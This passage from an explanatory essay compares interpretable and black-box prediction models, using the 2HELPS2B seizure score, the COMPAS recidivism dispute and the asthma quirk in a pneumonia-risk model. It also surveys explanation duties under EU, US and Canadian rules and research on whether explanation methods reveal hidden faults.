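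The safety of shorter monitoring is also hard to measure, because a hospital can't detect a silent seizure after it disconnects the EEG. In Texas, none of the low-scoring patients had a seizure during monitoring, and their records mentioned no visible seizures later. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) studied 235 patients at the University of North Carolina. Monitoring became shorter at every level of risk. Seizure detection didn't change for low- and medium-risk patients, but it fell markedly in the high-risk group. That group was too small to show whether the score caused the drop or whether these patients had fewer seizures.

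Clio Rubinos, one of the university's researchers, reported in VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* in 2025 that the score reduced monitoring of low-risk patients without compromising detection. Her report doesn't settle the question about high-risk patients. The hospital studies compared periods before and after the change but did not randomize patients, and they measured hours of monitoring, not survival or brain damage. The developers' claim that the score saves lives therefore depends on the reasonable but untested assumption that hospitals use the freed equipment to find seizures they would otherwise have missed.

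The score is now in routine use. Brandon Westover, one of its developers, estimates in Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) that at least 90% of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care use it, though this is a guess rather than a count.

Researchers have also tested new uses for the score, but only on past records. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine EEGs, rather than continuous recordings, from a hospital in Taiwan. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score is also related to recovery and death, and cautions that such uses need careful validation.

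Another interpretable model could help specialists recognise EEG patterns, which they must do before they can give points for them. Some of these patterns are hard to tell apart. Duke University's *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* describes a model that sorts EEG samples into seizures, four kinds of seizure-like activity and "other". Its developers used samples from more than 2,700 patients, which over 120 experts had classified. This model and the interpretable mammogram model that Donnelly described in 2026 are both research results, and neither has a record in hospitals comparable to that of 2HELPS2B.

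### COMPAS and the cost of secrecy

COMPAS gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of another arrest and a separate score for violent crime. Judges and other officials may consult it when deciding on bail, sentences or parole. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), collects up to 137 answers from defendants and their records, including some about their finances or their relatives' criminal history.

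The company behind COMPAS says that every agency using it has full access to its variables and scoring process, but defendants don't have that access. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS, partly because judges could disregard the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, object that judges often don't know how the score works either. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that themselves. They can't do this sensibly without knowing how much age or past arrests affect the score.

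Long forms also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

This figure overstates how often mistakes could affect the risk score. equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 answers help officials to assess a defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the violent-crime score uses at most 26 of the answers. Both counts could be correct if the company treats a summary of several answers as one input. At an illustrative error rate of 1%, 23% of forms would contain a mistake that could affect the score if it used 26 entries, and about 6% would if it used six.

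Making a scoring system transparent doesn't prevent data-entry mistakes, but it makes them easier to find afterwards. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes a Californian defendant who was scored with a simple, public system. He was released after someone entered too low a number for his criminal history, and he then killed a bystander. The researchers also found a man in the Florida data with 22 arrests, including one for attempted armed robbery, who had the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, they couldn't tell whether someone had entered the wrong data or the formula really rated him as low-risk.

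### Was COMPAS biased?

The news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that the predictions were right 61% of the time, with similar accuracy for black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%), but that the types of error differed by race. Among people who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

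Critics replied that the scores meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias. An invented example shows how both sides can point to correct numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 people | 30 people |
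| High score and arrested again | 36 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Low score | 40 people | 70 people |
| Low score and arrested again | 12 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
| False alarms among those not arrested again | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |

A high score means a 60% chance of being arrested again in both groups. But among people who are not arrested again, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to have a high score, because Group A has a higher rearrest rate. When rearrest rates differ, a score generally can't be equally reliable for both groups and also give them equal rates of false alarms. Choosing which of the two to equalise is a question of values. Neither measure corrects for the possibility that police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour.

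ProPublica also reported that black defendants received higher scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker dispute this by partly reconstructing the formula:

1. They looked for people with no criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age.
2. They plotted these lowest scores against age. The company's guide gives an equation in which age has a constant effect, so the points should have formed a straight line. Instead they formed a curve that was steepest at younger ages.
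3. They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.521 to 0.506.

ProPublica had divided people into only three age groups. If black defendants in the data were younger on average, its analysis could have attributed part of the effect of age to race. This is a good reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusion about the formula, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS treats the groups equally, because the researchers lacked the defendants' answers about work, education and drug use, which may be related to race. In response, Northpointe called the equation in its guide an informal description. The company could have settled much of the dispute by publishing the formula.

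ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some people who were arrested again but whose cases were too recent for a full two-year follow-up, while excluding people with equally recent cases who were not arrested again. This raised the apparent rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%, but barely changed the rates of false alarms and missed cases on which ProPublica's main claim depended.

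### Can three rules replace it?

The three-rule list from the CORELS algorithm uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. Angelino and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS on ten test samples from the Florida data. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between samples.

Neither result is impressive. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's data were arrested again, so predicting no arrest for everyone would be right about 55% of the time. On the corrected data, the same prediction would be right about 64% of the time, although both models' scores would also change.

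The rule lists had an advantage in this comparison because the algorithm learned them from data on people in the same county, whereas experts had designed COMPAS for wider use. Equivant raised a similar objection to another simple model, and argued that equal accuracy showed COMPAS was working well. Even so, if a few public facts predict arrests as accurately as a secret score, the company has to show how the secrecy benefits defendants.

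The rules don't remove the racial disparity. Angelino and colleagues found that both models produced more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. Rudin, Wang and Coker show that even a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They don't recommend using the three rules in court, but they argue that anyone can see what the rules do and criticise them, for example by asking whether a 19-year-old man without a record should count as a risk.

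Courts have options besides COMPAS and a three-rule model. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention many other risk scores that are already public. They also note that Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent, which would protect it from competitors without hiding it from defendants.

### What organisations say they want

In 2019, Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly served engineers. The users Krishna and colleagues interviewed for their 2022 study were data scientists. Neither study suggests that many organisations had started using explanations mainly to help the people their models were used to assess.

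In June and July 2026, the research company FT Longitude surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% would consider a less transparent model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models, and 92% had at least one model outside their formal controls. Ten percent said AI was already making credit or risk decisions on its own at scale, and 76% expected this within five years.

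SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the survey, sell AI products to banks, so they benefit from a finding that banks need better controls. The question about transparency was also hypothetical and covered more than lending. An executive might accept a black box for managing the bank's cash but not for rejecting mortgages. And 77% named regulatory or compliance concerns as a reason for limiting autonomous decisions, so many of those willing to give up transparency may not feel free to do so.

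The answer suggests that many banks value transparency more as a requirement they have to meet than for its own sake, and would give it up for a large enough gain. As foundation models for tables improve, more banks may face that choice.

### Why more organisations don't use them

A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but customers can apply a three-rule list for free once they have seen it. Rudin considers this the main obstacle to using interpretable models and thinks only policy can overcome it. She adds that the seller of a black box may suffer little from its mistakes. For example, the company that sold a risk score loses nothing if a wrong entry in the data keeps a prisoner in jail for extra years.

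FICO profits from its scorecards, which its own staff can read, by keeping the details from outsiders. A business can therefore make money from an interpretable model, but it may have to keep the model secret.

Public money paid for 2HELPS2B. Rudin told Duke Today that she could make her models public only because of how she was funded. Academics may release free models for courts and hospitals, but they have less reason to build a free credit score for a bank. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum to release a model, which would reward their work without requiring secrecy.

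Interpretable models can also require more computation and more work with experts to agree on sensible features and restrictions. Developing 2HELPS2B took several years and depended on hospitals describing EEG patterns in the same standard terms. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, this work is a smaller burden than the harm from a flawed model. A hospital can accept that argument more easily than a small lender that needs a model within a month.

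Many organisations also lack people with the skills to build and check interpretable models. Rudin wrote in 2018 that universities were training researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that common software offered little support for these methods. Free tools such as FasterRisk and the Explainable Boosting Machine have since made the technical part easier, but organisations still need a specialist, such as a neurologist or credit officer, who can tell whether a model's curves make sense.

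Existing systems can help or hinder interpretable models. Banks already have software, staff and approval procedures for scorecards, so a new scorecard is easier to introduce than a neural network. A court that has bought COMPAS would have to change its forms, contracts and training to replace it. At a hospital in Texas, even a free score that doctors could memorise needed a new template in the records and months of reminders.

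## What do laws and regulators require?

Most laws on automated decisions regulate how organisations explain their decisions and let them choose the model. Some give rights to the people a decision affects. Others, written mainly for banks and insurers, concern whether staff understand their institution's models well enough to control the risks.

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Status in December 2026 |
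|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | The person affected | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Organisations using the system, and people affected | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The refused applicant | In force |
| Model-risk guidance (US) | The bank's own staff | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | The institution's own staff | Takes effect in May 2027 |
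| NIST's four principles (US) | Whoever needs the explanation | Voluntary |

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

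Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to have an individual decision explained, because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's preamble. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

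The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment of CK. The agency objected that this was a trade secret, and lost in court in October 2019. By then it had told CK her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It disclosed nothing more after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court found signs that the agency's information was false, because it showed CK as having very good credit although the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

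An expert advised the Vienna court that CK needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the law required.

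The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and show her which of her personal data the agency used. It is required even when the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either.

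The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce even for a black box. But the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", and a small decision tree that imitates a black box may describe a procedure the black box doesn't follow. Although the judgment doesn't discuss post-hoc methods by name, a post-hoc explanation therefore seems to be enough under the GDPR if it is faithful to the model.

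Using an interpretable model doesn't automatically satisfy the judgment. An additive model with 30 curves is still a complex formula to most borrowers, so the lender would have to explain it in plainer terms. A three-line scorecard with a sentence or two of explanation might be enough, though the CJEU didn't consider models that short.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance this way.

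The right clearly applies only to decisions made without real human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender whose staff decide for themselves can still fall outside the rule.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. It classifies certain systems as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 13, developers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The mention of tools suggests legislators expected some systems to need post-hoc explanations.

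Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision. But a description of the system's role may contain less than an explanation of the "logic involved", which the GDPR requires. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its system estimated her risk at 55%, that its limit is 50%, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. This describes the system's role accurately but doesn't explain why the estimate was 55%. Courts will have to decide how much more the bank must say.

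The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, including credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on developers, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so someone refused credit may also have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

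### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, makes its terms worse or refuses to raise a credit limit. It applies whether a human or a computer made the decision.

The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the age of her car counted against her, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Listing "length of credit history" in the notice may be enough, even if the lender doesn't tell her how long a history she needs.

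Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. In both, the lender lists the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with other applicants. One method uses applicants who only just passed as the comparison group, and the other uses all applicants.

The table shows both methods applied to the invented loan scorecard, where more points mean more risk. The lender rejects anyone with three or more points, and the applicant has three. The averages are also invented.

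| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| High credit use | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Short history | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

The applicant's main problem is her short credit history if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but her late payments if it compares her with everyone. Both answers are correct, and a lender that gives two reasons will list the same two factors under either comparison. But if it gave only one, what she thought she should fix would depend on a comparison she never sees.

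A neural network or a large set of boosted trees has no points to compare, so a lender can instead rank the features by their Shapley values and describe the highest-ranked ones in the letter. The choice of comparison group affects this ranking too.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, so lenders that use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

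The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms and dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency says that it wants to issue guidance only where this reduces the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". It criticises some guidance for going beyond the law but identifies no error in the circular on algorithms.

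Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them and withdrawing the circular didn't change either. The withdrawal did remove an official statement of how the duty applies to black-box models. Lenders also have less reason to fear the CFPB, which said in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, though other federal agencies and the states share some of its powers.

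### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors worry that a bad model could cost a bank money, a problem they call model risk. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

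The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a bank might check that a model's design is sound. Reviewers can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the regulators think it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or to compare the model with alternatives. A bank could therefore review a black box without making it interpretable. But the guidance treats complexity as a source of risk and recommends more rigorous testing for more complex models, which gives simple ones a small advantage.

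The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, mainly for generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) calls these technologies "super intelligence", its new name for AI, and lists credit decisions among their uses. It suggests that banks classify a system by the harm it could do and how independently it acts, not by its technical sophistication, so being readable isn't enough to make a system low-risk. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can move money, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts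 internal documents.

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Refused applicants keep their rights under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but unlike examiners, they can't inspect a bank's models.

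Canada's rules go further. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers. An institution has to decide how explainable each model needs to be, based on factors such as the model's purpose, how independently it operates and how it could affect customers. Reviewers who didn't develop the model then assess whether it meets that standard, with more demanding reviews for riskier models.

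OSFI's guideline has no standard test of explainability, so an institution largely sets its own. For "black box approaches", the institution should consider other controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It can also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them or can justify using the model anyway. OSFI added more on explainability after companies asked for it during the consultation. The explanations are for the people who build, check, approve and use the model, and the guideline doesn't give refused customers a right to one.

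### NIST's voluntary principles

NIST, the American standards agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. No company has to follow them, but they separate requirements that laws often run together:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The intended audience can understand the explanation.
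- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The formula that the Vienna expert wanted CK to see would have been accurate, but most people wouldn't have found it meaningful. The agency's statement about equal weighting was easy to understand but apparently inaccurate. A company can follow NIST's principles with either interpretable models or post-hoc explanations.

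The laws on individual explanations do little to address knowledge limits. A lender might train its model on people with long credit records in the country, then receive an application from a recent immigrant. Under NIST's fourth principle, the model should flag that it has little basis for a prediction. If the lender refused her, a list of reasons wouldn't normally tell her this, even if every reason was accurate.

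### Do these rights help the person refused?

Sceptics doubt that an explanation lets anyone challenge a decision. They can cite Freiesleben and colleagues, who concluded that common explanation methods can't prove an error about a particular applicant, and Bordt and colleagues, who warned of manipulation. If CK learns that €200 more income would have got her the phone contract, the Vienna court might find this explanation sufficient, but it gives her no reason to think the refusal was wrong. On this view, the right to contest is close to a legal fiction, because the law assumes that the explanation equips her to argue, and in practice it doesn't.

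These rights are justified partly because they help people correct simpler mistakes. If a letter gives "recent late payments" as the reason and the applicant has never paid late, she knows that something is wrong. When the US Congress extended the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate report listed correcting such mistakes as one of the duty's purposes. The CJEU likewise treats an explanation as necessary for contesting a decision. CK's case supports this, since her request for information led a court to notice that the agency's account didn't match its assessment.

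CK's case also shows that the right may be of little use in practice, because few people would persist as long as she did. She won in 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get an explanation for the loss of a €10 contract.

Correcting mistakes may depend more on seeing the data than on understanding the model. The CJEU treats the two separately and bases the right to check one's data on a different part of Article 15. A post-hoc method could rank a false entry too low for the letter to mention, but a copy of the data would still contain it. An applicant who has both the letter and the data can look for the false entry and judge whether it mattered.

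American courts have argued that knowing they will have to explain their decisions also makes lenders less likely to discriminate in the first place. This benefit doesn't depend on the applicant's skill in using the reasons, but the reasons must be accurate, because a lender that can't tell why its model refused someone may not know that it is discriminating.

### Why black boxes remain legal

None of these rules prohibits a model just because people can't understand how it works. OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that the Canadian guideline "does not prohibit any specific modeling approaches", so that institutions can innovate. The GDPR restricts decisions made without a human, whether a three-line scorecard or a neural network makes them. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, whatever kind of model it contains.

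The American duty to give reasons comes closest to banning opaque models. If a lender can't find out why its model refused people, it can't write them an accurate letter, so it can't lawfully use the model for those decisions. Because this depends on what the lender can explain, better post-hoc explanation methods would make more models lawful. With the circular withdrawn, no current CFPB guidance specifies how accurate such a method has to be.

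A general ban would also be hard to write. Legislators would have to define an interpretable model, and listing permitted families of models wouldn't be enough, because interpretability also depends on a model's size.

Rudin proposed a narrower rule in 2018 that avoids some of this difficulty. Under it, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She also suggested a weaker version, in which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. No rule described here includes either requirement. The American guidance mentions comparing a model with alternatives, but the comparison is optional and the alternatives needn't be interpretable.

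The stricter rule would probably prohibit fewer models now than when Rudin proposed it, because foundation models often beat additive models on tabular data and many lenders could show a real gain in accuracy. The reporting rule would still be useful, because a regulator could see how large the gain was and decide whether it justified using a model that people can't understand.

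## Does understanding a model make it more reliable?

Rudin's proposed rule would make hospitals and lenders choose a readable model whenever it predicts as well as a black box. The rule appeals partly because people believe readable models are safer. That belief combines the claims that people can find faults by reading a model, that they can repair those faults, and that readable models fail less often when conditions change. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a doctor might spot an absurd rule but have no data for correcting it, and a fully readable model might still go wrong when a hospital changes how it records heart rates.

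### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested several kinds of machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for people who aren't very ill, safer. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the project still decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression.

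A rule-learning program was less accurate than the networks, but its rules were readable. It had produced the rule mentioned earlier, that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive extra care, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They couldn't inspect the networks for such patterns, so they judged them too dangerous to try on patients.

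Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the original study's 14,199 patient records and kept the rest for testing. The model has a curve for each of 46 features and heat maps for ten pairs of features. Asthma lowered the predicted risk again. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, may get care earlier and get more of it.

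The additive model was also at least as accurate as the black boxes they tried. The table gives the AUC for this task and for a second one, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
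| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom perhaps 470 died, so differences in AUC of 0.01 or less could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't include a neural network. In the 1990s, neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which suggests an AUC of around 0.86. The additive model matched the best of those networks, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk.

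None of these scores reveals the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the dangerous prediction counted as correct. A repair that protected asthmatics would probably have lowered the AUC. Caruana (2017) imagines a model that was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95. He would still not allow its use until an expert could understand and edit it.

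### Repairing a model by hand

An additive model is easy to edit because each feature has its own term. Suppose that everything else about a patient adds up to log-odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%, and that the model has learned a term of −0.5 for asthma. (The numbers are invented.) Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or redrawing it:

| Asthma term | Total | Predicted risk |
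|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (as learned) | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| 0 (deleted) | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| +0.5 (redrawn) | −1.7 | 15.4% |

Editing the finished model is safer than dropping the asthma column and retraining, because retraining without a feature changes the curves for related features. The curve for wheezing, which is also in the data, could pick up part of the asthma pattern, and a reader would be less likely to notice it there.

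Choosing the new value is the hard part, because the data contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to show whether +0.5 is better than +0.2 or +1. A doctor has to supply the number, and the test set can't be used to check it. Caruana and colleagues didn't try the repaired model on patients, so nobody knows how many lives the edit would have saved.

Reading the model also helps only if the reader knows medicine. In the model, very low blood pressure raises the predicted risk and chest pain lowers it. A programmer would have no reason to doubt one of these effects more than the other.

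Even a doctor is more likely to notice a curve that slopes the wrong way than one that is too shallow. If cancer patients also received extra care that removed half of their added risk, the model would still show cancer as dangerous, as the doctor expects, but its risk predictions for these patients would be too low to use in deciding whom to send home.

Sometimes experts can't tell whether they have found a fault. The predicted risk jumps at about age 86, perhaps because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or perhaps by accident. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump is still there.

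A model can also be too large to read in full. The model for hospital readmission has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues examined only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. This explains those three predictions well, but it could easily miss a faulty term, and it would miss any term that wrongly lowered a patient's risk, as the asthma term did.

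### What the engineers noticed

Rudin draws a similar lesson from a project on New York's electrical grid. Starting in 2007, her team worked to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and boosting did no better than logistic regression. The team showed its logistic regression models to the power engineers, whose comments revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records had arisen. According to Rudin, correcting these led to significant improvements.

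The model ranked tens of thousands of manholes in Manhattan by their risk of a serious event, and the engineers could also look at the data about each manhole. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that collected this data automatically. Before this work, a study of a single manhole took several days and was still incomplete. The report cards also helped the team remove outliers and features that only seemed to be predictive.

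A feature can seem predictive because of how people keep records. Imagine that dispatchers write many tickets about a manhole after a fire, and some are mistakenly dated before it. The number of earlier tickets will then appear to predict the fire. An engineer who reads the tickets for that manhole can see what happened.

A report card describes a manhole rather than the model, so the team could also have used report cards to check a black box's rankings. The weights in the logistic regression presumably helped the engineers decide which features to question. But no second team tried a black box with report cards, and Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, so it is hard to say how much the readable model contributed. The project is better evidence that experts should examine the data than that they need to understand every step of a prediction.

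### Cues nobody suspected

In both projects people found faults, but nobody knows how many they missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. Most of these tests use image classifiers with post-hoc explanations.

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early experiment when they introduced LIME in 2016. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

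This was an easy case because the snow was large and visible, and nearly half of the students had already thought of it. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who had earlier tested saliency maps on random networks, tested them on several kinds of fault. When they trained a network on birds and dogs with different backgrounds, the maps marked the background. But the maps didn't reliably reveal training images with wrong labels. People asked to judge whether a network was defective relied mainly on its predictions and failed to identify defective networks from the maps.

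In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test, which assumed that the user didn't know what to look for. They planted cues in images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and then tried to reveal the cues with maps of important pixels, scores for named concepts, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. None of these methods was effective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. The maps also suggested that some networks relied on a planted cue when they didn't.

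Concept scores also require the user to supply examples of the concept. A user who suspects that the network uses blur can confirm it this way, but the scores won't reveal it to someone who hasn't thought to test for blur.

An additive model has an advantage in exposing unsuspected faults because it lists every feature it uses. If a lender's model gives points for the branch where a customer applied, the branch appears on the list even if nobody suspected it mattered. But a feature that looks legitimate can still stand in for something else, as asthma did for intensive care among pneumonia patients. To test this fairly, researchers could add such a pattern to patient data and count how many doctors find it in the model's curves. Until someone does this, the evidence that readable models expose unsuspected faults consists mainly of cases like the pneumonia model.

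### Do readable models last longer?

Finding and fixing faults in readable models doesn't show that they perform better than black boxes under new conditions. Billa and colleagues compared models under distribution shift but included no black boxes, so their results can't answer this question.

Reading a model can at least help people foresee a failure. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate recorded as 0, which means that nobody measured it or the doctor assumed it was normal. When Caruana and colleagues looked into the odd shape of the model's heart-rate curve, they found no recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital adopts the model and enters real measurements, most of its patients will have heart rates that are missing from the training data, and the model's predictions for them will depend on how the algorithm happened to fill the gap.

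Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives two reasons why opaque models are a concern in medicine. They can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it came from, which is this kind of problem, and harder for doctors to decide well with a model's help. However, a simple chart of the training data would also show the heart-rate gap, so staff could find it without understanding the model if they thought to draw the chart.

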